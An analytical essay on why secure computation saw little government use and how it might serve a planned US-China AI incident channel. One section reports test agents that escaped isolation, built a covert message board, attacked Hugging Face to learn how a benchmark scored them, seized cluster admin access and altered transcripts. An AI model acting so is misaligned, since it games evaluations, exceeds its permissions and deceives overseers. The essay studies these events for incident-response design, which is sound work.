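Sharing agreements were even harder. After consulting lawyers, including those at Veterans Affairs, the team concluded that it could not develop a new kind of agreement for privacy technologies and get it accepted within 10 to 11 months, almost the full length of the project. An earlier consortium project had also already covered much of the drafting. The sponsor therefore agreed that the team should focus on getting each data owner's permission and documenting how that went.

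The team did not attempt security accreditation because it had no time for the process. A US agency normally has to grant a system an "authority to operate" before the system may handle sensitive data. The team's experience therefore provides no evidence of how long accreditation would take or whether the tool would pass.

The case is unusually good evidence that the difficulty of getting approval limited operational use, because its set-up ruled out several other explanations. The records described no real people, so a leak could not have exposed a patient or a customer. The delays came before the analysis could start, so slow protocols did not cause them. The bank apparently cared about who would hold copies of its files.

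The team needed copies of the data to demonstrate secure multiparty computation (MPC), although MPC was supposed to make such copies unnecessary. Researchers have to know what a dataset contains before they write a program to analyze it, and they may not look at the data without a signed agreement. The data owners could have run exploratory scripts for them, but rarely had the staff or the motivation. One organization on the team therefore obtained the synthetic data through the ordinary legal process and ran the scripts itself.

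As a remedy, the team proposes a web portal where a data owner could run the researcher's queries with a few clicks and send out only cryptographic shares. The team has given the design to the group behind a planned National Secure Data Service but has not tried it with an owner of real data.

This evidence comes from one civilian project, as described by its contractor. The contractor, a cryptography company, may notice legal delays at other organizations more readily than faults in its own software, although it is open about those faults too. An intelligence agency acting on orders from above might get its data faster than a contractor that relies on a bank's voluntary cooperation, but the agency's accreditation rules are unlikely to be looser.

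### Finished programs and new ones

The software in the case study was much better than what the SPAR operators had tried ten years earlier. VaultDB translates queries in SQL, the standard database language, into MPC protocols, which a library called EMP-toolkit runs. America's DataHub Consortium describes this software as mature. But the study also needed linear regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others, and SQL is poorly suited to that. The main maintainer of EMP-toolkit happened to be on the team and quickly wrote the cryptographic code by hand, but few agencies could count on such help.

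The team used AI tools to draft some of the code, which sped up the work considerably, but cryptographers still had to debug and revise the drafts. The team judged it impractical in the near term to automatically translate ordinary Python or R programs into efficient MPC, which is close to what HECTOR set out to do in 2019. It suggested that the government instead offer ready-made modules for common statistics.

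The system also lacked a standard way to manage accounts for people working on several studies at once. Matching names with typing errors takes orders of magnitude more computation than exact matching, so each data owner would have to clean its data first. The library's license had no patent terms, so the maintainer had to add a second license that included them.

Immature software makes each new use harder and can produce serious errors. For example, two of the SPAR systems answered forbidden queries. But it seems less likely to be the main obstacle, because in the education trial a non-specialist could run the finished program and it still went unused.

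### Costs for the owner, benefits for someone else

A data owner that agrees to a joint calculation has to pay lawyers, prepare its records and accept some risk, while the results often go to someone else. Secure computation reduces the risk but does not give the owner a reason to take part. The case study found that a private company needs its own business reason before it will involve its legal department. Veterans Affairs had a reason to take part because the results could help the people it serves.

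According to the abstract of a workshop talk published by NIST, US and EU laws allow financial institutions to work together on suspicious activity, but few take part because of concerns about data ownership and about revealing information to competitors. Encryption could ease the concern about competitors, provided that the bank's lawyers trust it.

Whether an organization trusts MPC depends partly on precedent. One hospital told the case study's team that it preferred secure hashing, in which each organization turns identifying details into codes and then compares the codes. The team considered MPC's guarantee stronger, but the hospital had seen hashing work in an earlier city-wide study. *‘Secret Shares’ of Patient Health Data Enable Secure Multiparty Research* (Borfitz, 2024) reports on the first international clinical study to use MPC. One of the study's leaders, Hendrik Ballhausen,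 called the method "severely underused" because it is complex and few data security experts know it. European hospitals could evidently approve MPC, but in 2024 applicants could cite only one such study as precedent.

Agencies that trust each other can often work together without privacy-preserving computation. The J5, a group of tax-crime agencies from five countries, holds joint events called Challenges, the first in the Netherlands in 2018 (J5, 2024). Investigators and data scientists from every member bring real datasets and look for connections, working within existing laws and treaties. They can follow up an odd result immediately, which a protocol limited to one fixed query does not allow.

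The two US demonstrations are weak evidence of demand because both reproduced analyses that the data owners could already obtain in other ways. Lincoln's evaluators had warned after the SPAR pilot that users with existing access would notice the slower searches but not the gain in privacy. This problem and the availability of good-enough sharing together explain well why friendly agencies made limited use of the technology. They don't explain its limited use among organizations that share nothing at all, for which cryptographers designed it.

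### Rules and leaks that few projects reached

The SPAR pilot showed that it is hard to write an owner's rules in a form that software can enforce, and this remains a research problem. The University of Pennsylvania's *TIDES* describes a project that is developing formal languages for regulations and study plans, along with a form of MPC for cases in which regulations forbid sharing even encrypted data. A regulator may consider sharing an encrypted record to be disclosure even if an engineer does not.

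In the federal case study, the problem arose earlier, when the bank's staff declined to clarify their terms. Without that clarification, their rules could not be expressed in any formal language.

Leakage through results may become a larger obstacle. America's DataHub Consortium reasons that owners who refuse to share data without MPC are also unlikely to let anyone publish exact results from it. Most statistical uses would then need differential privacy as well. The team did not have to solve this because its data was synthetic. The education trial avoided much of the difficulty by releasing only averages over large groups. A coalition of three navies is too small for averaging to hide each member's data.

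So far, the evidence about leakage comes mostly from laboratory work and calculations. Few projects have reached the stage where data owners judge a specific output and could reject it because of leakage, so the scarcity of such rejections does not mean that owners do not mind it.

### Matching suspects across Europe

European governments use one privacy-preserving system across borders. Every EU country has a financial intelligence unit, which receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and others. A money launderer may appear in several units' files without any unit knowing that the others are interested. The units exchange information through the FIU.net network, which gained a matching tool named Ma3tch in April 2014.

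The method also runs on FCInet, a separate network for tax and financial-crime agencies whose members created, finance and govern it. According to FCInet, matching works as follows:

1. An agency chooses some of its records and turns them into a filter, a file in which codes replace the readable details.
2. It chooses which other agencies will receive the filter.
3. Each recipient compares its own records with the filter on its own computers.
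4. If there is a hit, the agencies can decide whether to exchange the actual information.

Suppose Belgium's unit puts the names of 500 suspects into a filter and sends it to Italy's unit, which checks 20,000 of its own names against it and gets three hits. Some hits may be false because the tool looks for approximate matches, but the Italian unit now knows that Belgium probably has information on those three people, and can ask for it. The Italian unit has not received a readable list of Belgium's other suspects, and Belgium has seen none of the Italian names.

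This does much the same thing as private set intersection (PSI), but with a weaker privacy guarantee. The recipient compares names on its own computers, so it could presumably test any name, such as those of all its politicians, without the sender noticing. In a PSI protocol, the sender has to take part in each run and can limit the number of runs. The Commission, in a published description quoted in Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025), calls the searches "pseudonymous", a word privacy lawyers use for data that someone could still link to a person.

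Even a tool as simple as Ma3tch spread slowly. According to the European Commission's *assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019), 15 units used it in February 2017, almost three years after its introduction, and 18 did so that December, when the EU had 28 members. The number of filters rose from 90 at the end of 2016 to 126 in April 2018. EU law already obliged the units to cooperate in matching their data anonymously, and Europol, the EU police agency that then hosted the network, was urging them to do so. The Commission concluded that the units were not using the tool to its full potential, and several units formed a working group to promote it.

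The units were almost as reluctant to send each other readable information. In 2018, 16 member states each sent fewer than 100 reports to other countries on their own initiative, and six did not use that function of the network at all. The European Commission's *On improving cooperation between EU Financial Intelligence units* (2017) lists the reasons. Many units needed clearance from another body, often the police, before they could share. Some could not obtain the information in their own country, and other units refused to help them because they could not offer the same help in return. Units also placed unjustified limits on how others could use or pass on the information they received, particularly if the suspected crime was a tax offense or the two countries' laws treated it differently. A matching tool can reveal that two units have a suspect in common, but it does not remove these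 obstacles to sharing information about that suspect.

The system is still in use. A rebuilt FIU.net went live on February 3, 2025, and Global Government Fintech reports that the units of all 27 member states, Norway's unit and Europol use the network. Liechtenstein and Iceland were due to join. The new version still includes matching, now in real time. The Commission is due to hand the network to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority by July 2027, and Transparency International EU expects that authority to be fully operational in 2028 (*FIUs EU institutional framework*, 2026). Published figures count the participating units and filters, not the investigations that a match has helped, so the tool's value is hard to judge.

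### What the financial units had in place

Balboni and Macenaite published a legal case study of Ma3tch, *Privacy by design and anonymisation techniques in action*, in August 2013, eight months before the technology joined the network. EU law then required the units to match data anonymously, so an official who wanted to use the tool could cite that duty. The US case study's team had no comparable duty to cite and had to persuade each owner separately.

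After a match, units could also use their existing procedure for requesting information from each other, which a new EU directive tightens. The directive's text (Council of the EU, 2024) gives a unit five working days to answer if it has the information or can look it up directly, and one day in urgent cases, with limited extensions. The unit may refuse only in exceptional circumstances, and the requesting unit generally needs its consent before passing the information on. The new authority may suspend the access of a unit that endangers the network's security. In 2019 many units still took up to a month to reply, so a protocol that ran for an hour would have made little difference.

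Owners control the system by choosing which records to include and who receives them. Unlike owners in SPAR, they do not have to anticipate every question. Every unit is both an owner and a querier, so an agency that takes the risk of sharing can expect something in return.

FIU.net and FCInet each have an organization responsible for keeping them running after upgrades. Europol took over FIU.net in 2016, and the European Commission took it over in 2021. According to FCInet, the Dutch finance ministry's investigators host its permanent secretariat, and members fund it through annual contributions. By contrast, IARPA and DARPA programs end after a few years.

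Because all these conditions were present together, Europe's experience cannot show which of them mattered most. It also does not show that governments will accept full MPC, since the tool that lasted uses only modest cryptography. It does count against two of the suggested obstacles, slow execution and complicated rules. The tool was a quick yes-or-no check with two settings, so neither obstacle can have held it back, yet more than a third of the units still did not use it in 2017.

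Some legal doubts also remained after the technology was in use. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) examines FCInet and points out that agencies send its filters without a prior request. Tax treaties usually allow states to exchange only information that is "foreseeably relevant", meaning there is a reasonable possibility that the recipient can use it. GLOBTAXGOV's *The Standard of Foreseeable Relevance in Privacy Enhanced Tax Information Exchange* discusses how filters fit that standard. The standard is difficult to apply because a filter may cover hundreds of people, and nobody knows which of them are relevant until the recipient has compared the names.

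### Use that stays secret

Intelligence agencies may use secure computation without telling anyone. When IARPA asked for ideas that led to HECTOR, Schneier guessed in *DNI Wants Research into Secure Multiparty Computation* (2017) that the government wanted to analyze data collected under different surveillance authorities. In the comments, a reader who had tried to found an MPC company recalled an investor's warning that the NSA would probably copy the technology and run its own version. The reader's account is unverified, and the investor was speculating.

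Pirk, the NSA's private search software, is better evidence of secret use, because outsiders learned it had been used operationally only when government programmers wanted to publish the code. There could well be other systems in use whose code nobody wanted to publish. Secret use is most plausible within one government, where an agency searches outside data or two offices combine databases under the same security rules.

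Secret use is less plausible for coalitions, though allies have kept larger secrets, because each ally would have to accredit the system and its own lawyers would have to agree to it. One of SPAR's operators also said that the pilot offered a new capability, which suggests that hidden search was not yet common in at least that operator's office in 2015. More importantly, secrecy cannot explain why civilian statistics offices, counties and hospitals have adopted so few of these systems, since they have no reason to hide them and often advertise them.

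### Science, software and companies

Another of Schneier's readers, discussing PROCEED and Brandeis, thought DARPA wanted to develop the technology so that the government could buy finished software if it ever needed it. If so, defenders of the programs could argue that DARPA and IARPA should be judged by the science, software libraries and companies that their money helped create, rather than by routine use.

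The research programs produced useful technology and expertise. SPAR made encrypted search of large databases fast enough for many queries. After its typhoon scenario, Jana was used to analyze Allegheny County's records. Stealth had the expertise to take on a civilian project in 2025, when it could also build on mature public libraries. Some research had to come before legal approval, because no lawyer could have approved a system that took weeks to answer a question.

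IARPA and DARPA both evidently hoped for users, since IARPA paid for a pilot with real operators and DARPA's contractors presented naval exercises as a transition. Companies such as Stealth and Enveil remain poor evidence of demand as long as their customers are mainly research offices. Stealth's 2025 contract paid for another case study, and much of Enveil's public record consists of awards to develop or adapt its product.

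If the aim was to create an option for later, the science may still have succeeded, but the limited use so far suggests that more research of the same kind will not increase use much. Faster chips and better compilers would not have secured the bank's permission or given the Department of Education a reason to change its annual exchange. The case study's advice is to settle data rights early, pay the partners who have to do the work and find a champion inside each organization. Such work yields few publications, and a research agency may not be the right body to fund it.

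Even the software from these programs can be hard to reuse. Stealth had built an MPC prototype in an earlier military project called Catalyst. The company would have had to go through DARPA's public release process to release information about the prototype to its civilian sponsor's project.

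## What the record implies for AI incident channels between rivals

Most projects so far involved agencies or allies that could already share a good deal by ordinary means. The United States and China share very little about AI, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Secure computation could help with some of the messages such a channel might carry, but the most urgent ones need only plain language and proof of who sent them.

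### What Washington and Beijing have announced

The White House published the agreement late on September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. They announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two points and no further detail.

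The U.S. and Chinese statements use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. China's statement calls it AI. The difference is harmless if the terms mean the same thing, but an official could later argue that an "SI incident" involves only the most advanced systems. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

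US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

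Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent's account of the meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covered human control of military decisions but not the incident channel. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

Political conditions for such a channel are poor. Lim and Kok describe accusations of AI theft alongside the plan for alerts about incidents that threaten national security in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent told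 CNBC the next day that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

EconoTimes also cites two outside experts. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details. Secure computation might help with such exchanges.

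### Proposals on paper

Most suggestions for using privacy technology to share information about AI incidents are only outlines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists "privacy-preserving incident sharing mechanisms" among the projects still to be done. It suggests removing names, combining figures and controlling access. It also proposes a central organization through which AI developers would share security information. This could suit companies that trust the same organization, but two rival governments would struggle to find one they both trust.

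Work on verifying AI treaties is more ambitious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing, and describes the latter as potentially "highly applicable". But each government would presumably distrust a chip designed by a company in the other's country.

Verification also has an easier starting point than incident reporting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the computing power used to train a model as a stand-in for danger, because the field does not yet understand safety well enough to use anything better. This measure is crude, but a protocol can compare it with a limit, whereas incidents rarely come with such a number.

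### Matching, counting and describing

The parties to a secure computation must agree on the function before they enter any data, so whether it can help with an incident message depends on what the message has to convey.

| Kind of message | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a known indicator | "Have you also seen this malicious file?" | Private set intersection (PSI) |
| Counting, or comparing with a threshold | "Have our companies together had more than ten escapes this year?" | Secure multiparty computation (MPC) |
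| Describing something new | "Our agents have found a way to talk to each other, and this is how" | Readable text, with ordinary encryption and a digital signature |

An alert about a new danger has to contain information that neither side had thought to ask for. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a form for AI companies to send to their own government soon after an incident, with space for a short account of what happened, its effects and the company's response. The proposal follows rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which require similarly short and early notices. The same form would suit a message between governments. Encrypted computation would add nothing, because the sender wants the recipient to read the whole message.

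### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. Some of the tasks were impossible. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on a message board they had made. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym scored their answers.

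OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together show who knew what at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI responds to a related security incident, but the leaders in charge do not know about the board |
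| July 10 to 12 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it, without knowing which model was behind the attack |
| July 19 | An OpenAI alert flags unusual activity, and agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
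| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and the public |

The strongest argument for secure computation is the gap between July 16 and July 20. Hugging Face had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and extracted indicators of compromise, traces such as files and server addresses that identify an attack. OpenAI's logs presumably contained some of the same traces. If the two companies had compared indicators on July 16, they might have found the connection four days earlier, before the agents gained administrator access at OpenAI.

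But PSI would have found a match only if OpenAI had entered the right data, and until July 19 it had no reason to list its own test machines as suspected attackers. To find a match earlier, it would have had to routinely compare everything those machines contacted, which involves far more data than a list of known incidents. Many traces would also have pointed away from OpenAI, because the agents worked from short-lived virtual machines, moved their control points between public services and used a hijacked application on another company's cloud. The 14 exposed credentials that an agent had collected would have been better indicators, since few innocent users would have had the same set.

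Hugging Face could also have published its indicators. Every AI developer could then have checked its own logs without revealing anything about them, and without a protocol. PSI is worth using only if the victim also wants to hide its indicators, for example because they show how it detected the attack. A company would often be willing to publish them once it had revoked the stolen credentials, but an intelligence agency usually would not.

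Counting would have worked less well. Suppose OpenAI had agreed to raise an alarm when more than 100 agents cooperated outside their permitted environment. On July 11 the true number was in the hundreds, but OpenAI would have entered zero in good faith. The count was one of the last facts to emerge. The figures of 1,200 and 700 came from an investigation in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

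| Fact about the incident | Could the parties have framed it as a function beforehand? |
|---|---|
| The same credential or file appears in both companies' records | Yes, if both had entered the right traces |
| An AI system entered another organization's computers without permission | Yes, as a yes-or-no question, but OpenAI could not have answered it before July 20 |
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 attacked | Only if someone had foreseen unauthorized cooperation on this scale |
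| The agents turned a store of software packages into a message board | No |
| They attacked an outside company to learn how a test scored them | No |

The last two facts were the most useful to other AI developers, who could check their own package stores and tests. Even experts with direct access struggled to describe what had happened, so a database field defined in June would not have helped. METR's team at first thought that "PHASEONE", a term common on the message board, was a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

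When descriptions are readable, the sender again has to decide what to withhold. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others, and OpenAI removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The two sides negotiated the wording much as intelligence agencies do when they prepare a version of a report for an ally, but a government would be much stricter with a rival.

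The case also adds a new source of false inputs, since a company could unintentionally enter data that its own AI system had falsified. The agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small changes of this kind in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. If the company had committed to its logs cryptographically as it wrote them, others could later confirm that nobody had changed them since, but the false commands would have been in the logs from the start.

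Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese platform. Its engineers would have known only that an AI system was attacking them. Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was using a hosted model or one that anyone could download, and a Chinese victim might well have suspected the US government. The most valuable message to the victim would have been that an American company's agents had broken in during a test, that the company had stopped them, and which credentials to revoke. Such a case is realistic, since EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during another internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics.

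### Comparing incident fingerprints

Matching is the most natural use of secure computation in a channel, but it also gives a dishonest party a chance to spy. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem among cooperating institutions. In a Canadian program, 106 research and education institutions search their combined network logs for signs of attack, such as one internet address contacting many institutions. They hesitate to hand over complete logs, which contain personal information and details unrelated to any attack. Under the proposed protocol, each institution would learn only which addresses in its own logs also appear in the logs of enough others.

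Two governments could also compare fingerprints of past incidents, which are short codes that a public formula calculates from a file, a server address or a stolen credential. As with the navies' exercise areas, exchanging the codes directly would hide little, since a computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses. The governments would use private set intersection (PSI), for example the method in which each side raises the codes to its own secret power.

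Suppose countries A and B each enter four fingerprints, and both learn the matches. If B is honest, they find that the same malicious dataset has hit both countries, and their experts can discuss it openly. But B could replace three of its entries with addresses of servers its own spies use.

| | A's list | B's honest list | B's probing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Malicious dataset | Malicious dataset | Malicious dataset |
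| Entry 2 | Server 17 | Server 52 | Server 17 |
| Entry 3 | Stolen credential | Different stolen credential | Server 18 |
| Entry 4 | Attack program | Fake login page | Server 19 |
| Matches with A's list | – | Malicious dataset | Malicious dataset, Server 17 |

B now knows that A has discovered Server 17 but probably not the other two. B can move its operation before A acts. The protocol has worked correctly. A has no proof that B cheated, because B could claim that Server 17 had attacked it too.

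Limiting the length of the lists prevents cruder guessing. With no limit, B could enter all 4.3 billion addresses and recover every address on A's list. With a limit of 1,000 entries a week, that would take more than 80,000 years. But the limit does little against the targeted probe, because B already knows which few addresses it cares about. Requiring B to commit to its list in advance does not help either, because B doesn't need to adjust its guesses.

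It helps somewhat that A also learns about the match. A might conclude that B has some connection with Server 17 and watch it more closely, so asking is risky for B. B could avoid this risk by reading the result first and breaking off before A receives it, unless the protocol makes this difficult. A could also require an authority to certify that each fingerprint comes from a real incident, but one that both governments trust would be hard to find.

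Involving more parties offers better protection but can miss incidents that few companies have seen. Suppose three AI companies from each country take part and the protocol reveals only fingerprints that at least three of the six hold. B's government could tell two of its companies to enter the same guess, and a match would then show that at least one company in A had it too. A stricter rule could require at least two companies on each side, so that B would learn only about indicators that at least two of A's companies had seen, which are less likely to be secret. But under that rule, an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, with one company at each end, would never produce a match.

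AI attackers also make fingerprints less reliable. A fingerprint changes completely if a single character of a file changes, and an agent can easily write a slightly different program for each target. Matching would work best for things an attacker reuses, such as a leaked credential or a base server.

### Comparing without confessing

Governments may also hesitate to be the first to admit an embarrassing incident. A small two-party calculation could help, provided they choose a function that reveals little. Suppose each country enters a 1 for every type of serious AI incident it has had this year and a 0 for the rest. For each type, the protocol multiplies the two entries, so the result is 1 only if both countries have had that type of incident.

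The table uses the four types of risk in the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models.

| Type of incident | A enters | B enters | Both learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful manipulation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each country learns that the other has also lost control of an AI system, so neither has to admit it alone. A also learns that B reported no cyberattack. A learns nothing about whether B reported harmful manipulation, because A entered 0 and the result would have been 0 whatever B entered.

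The computation is small. For each type, B offers two answers, numbered 0 and 1. Answer 0 is 0, and answer 1 is B's entry. A uses oblivious transfer to fetch the answer whose number matches its own entry, without B learning which one. A therefore gets 0 if it entered 0 and B's entry if it entered 1. A then tells B the result, and a stronger version of the protocol can stop A from misreporting it.

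A could enter 1 everywhere to find out everything B entered. But B would see a 1 for each of its own incidents and believe A had suffered the same ones, so A would have admitted to failures it never had. Lying is therefore less attractive than with the fingerprints, where a false entry did B very little harm. Either side could still enter 0 to hide an incident.

The broad categories make agreement easier but carry little information. "Loss of control" could cover 700 agents attacking a company or one agent ignoring an instruction to stop. The method would therefore be useless in an emergency but would suit a scheduled meeting, where it could show which subjects both sides have a reason to discuss.

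### From allies to rivals

The limited use of secure computation among friends suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. Allies and friendly agencies were in a better position than rivals to adopt secure computation, because they trusted each other and often had legal agreements in place.
2. They still rarely used it for routine work.
3. The obstacles that held them back will hold rivals back too.
4. Rivals face further obstacles. They have no neutral server, they may cheat, and they may doubt each other's software.
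5. Rivals will therefore not use it.

The claim that allies rarely used the technology is well supported, apart from whatever intelligence agencies do in secret. The claim that allies were better placed than rivals to use it is only half right, because trust makes permission easier to get but also reduces the need for cryptography. Tax investigators from five countries can bring their data to the same room, so they gain little from a protocol that hides it. American and Chinese AI developers can't share data that way, so they have more need for such a protocol.

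The operators in IARPA's 2015 pilot said they would accept slow searches to get data they did not have. But they only had to receive data, whereas each government in an incident channel would also have to provide some.

Approval would probably be harder to get than it was for the civilian projects that waited months for it. American incident data belongs mostly to companies, whose lawyers would have to agree to a calculation with a foreign government. METR wrote that it was aware while drafting its report that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Companies have even less reason to help a rival country's officials. The September agreement gives officials on both sides something to cite, much as EU law did for Europe's financial intelligence units, but a sentence in a fact sheet carries less weight than a legal duty.

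An incident channel between rivals would need little computation because it would carry few messages. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and presumably only the most serious would reach a channel between governments. Even a protocol a million times slower than ordinary computation could compare a few hundred fingerprints in time. But slow computation was not the main obstacle for allies, so removing it improves the odds of success only a little. Officials can also write a handful of messages a year by hand.

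The additional obstacles that rivals face are less serious than they first appear:

- **No neutral server.** Two governments can run PSI or oblivious transfer directly with each other, as two satellite operators can with the protocol designed in 2016.
- **Cheating.** Protocols that resist malicious parties cost more, but the extra cost is negligible for such small inputs. They still cannot prevent false entries. Satellite operators at least share the consequences of a collision, whereas a government that hides an AI incident may suffer no harm from doing so.
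- **Doubtful software.** Each side can write its own program from a public specification, and a basic matching program is short enough for experts to check line by line. The program should run on a separate computer that holds only the fingerprints, in case the other side finds a flaw in it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues for going further and developing verification tools jointly, because both sides would trust the tools more and be more likely to use them. It also warns that one side could hide a backdoor in a joint tool, and that some verification work could help a rival by revealing unknown properties of models. Matching fingerprints carries little risk of revealing such properties because it does not examine the models. Separate programs reduce the risk of a backdoor but give up some of the trust gained by working together.

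Rivals will probably not use secure computation in the next few years, though the argument does not prove that they never will. The main obstacle is that Washington and Beijing have not agreed on what an incident is, so there is no function for a protocol to compute. Allies knew what they wanted to calculate when they asked for a count of hospital berths or a list of common suspects.

### How long the secrets have to last

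Recent warnings about weak encryption, which led to the pause in AI-enabled research on cryptography, give officials another reason to hesitate. None of the reported findings breaks the protocols discussed here, but either government could keep the messages it received and extract the other's list if someone later solved the underlying mathematical problem. The method with two secret powers is known to be vulnerable in this way, because a large quantum computer could work out the powers.

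The governments could not avoid the risk by using secret sharing alone. Comparing incident types requires multiplying secret bits, and two parties cannot multiply even two of them in a way that protects both parties against unlimited computing power. Unless rivals add a third server that colludes with neither, they have to rely on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve.

How much this matters depends on the data. A revoked credential or an abandoned server address loses most of its value within days. The fact that a government discovered a foreign spy operation, and how it did so, may remain sensitive for decades. A sensible rule would be to enter only indicators the government would be willing to see published in a year or two. This would also limit the damage from probing, but it would exclude some of the indicators for which PSI has the greatest advantage over publication.

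Signed alerts are less exposed because a digital signature only needs to resist forgery while the recipient is deciding whether to act on the message. If someone learns to forge it ten years later, the recipient will already have dealt with the incident. Both sides should still be able to replace their signature scheme quickly, since a forged warning during a crisis could do great harm.

### What could work, and what has to come first

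Signed, readable alerts are the most feasible use of cryptography in the channel, although they involve no secure computation. A government could also use commitments without the other's cooperation. It could calculate a fingerprint of its full internal report combined with a long random number, then send the fingerprint with its first alert while keeping the report and number secret. If it later released both, the other side could recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had rewritten the report. This might help if one government accused the other of inventing an excuse after the fact, but it would not show that the original report was true.

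A limited trial of fingerprint matching is also feasible, preferably between companies' security teams and with old indicators at first. Comparing types of incident is technically easier still, but its value depends on both sides answering honestly. Searching each other's incident databases or running computations on full agent transcripts looks unrealistic. Both would require detailed rules about who may ask what, which caused trouble even in a pilot within one country. METR has also found such transcripts hard to interpret, even with full access.

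Nobody can negotiate the terms while an attack is under way, so the governments would have to settle several matters in advance.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) considers which criteria and thresholds should trigger an alert, and cites agreements on nuclear accidents and disease. Under the International Health Regulations, for instance, a country answers four questions about an outbreak, such as whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and must notify the World Health Organization if at least two answers are yes. Similar questions about AI would have covered the Hugging Face break-in even if no one had foreseen the message board. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that Chinese, American and European policies are moving toward similar ideas about catastrophic risks and rapid reporting,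 which gives negotiators some common ground.

A government will hesitate to send a warning if the recipient could treat it as a confession. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the two governments could adopt the same principle. They should also agree on how soon the recipient must reply and how to interpret a failure to reply.

Each side needs named staff on duty at all hours to send and receive messages, as well as translators and a verified copy of the other side's signature key. The staff also need a quick way to reach the companies. In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI team had noticed the message board weeks before the leaders who handled the July 5 incident learned of it, so anyone who called the wrong office would have received an honest but false denial.

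The governments would have to agree on how to calculate and compare fingerprints. The same event gets two different fingerprints if one side records it as 17:24 in universal time and the other as 01:24 the next day in Beijing time. The governments would therefore have to fix the format of every entry, along with the length of the lists, the number of comparisons and who learns the result. They would also have to decide what happens after a match, because a government that learns only that both sides hold the same file still has to ask what the file did.
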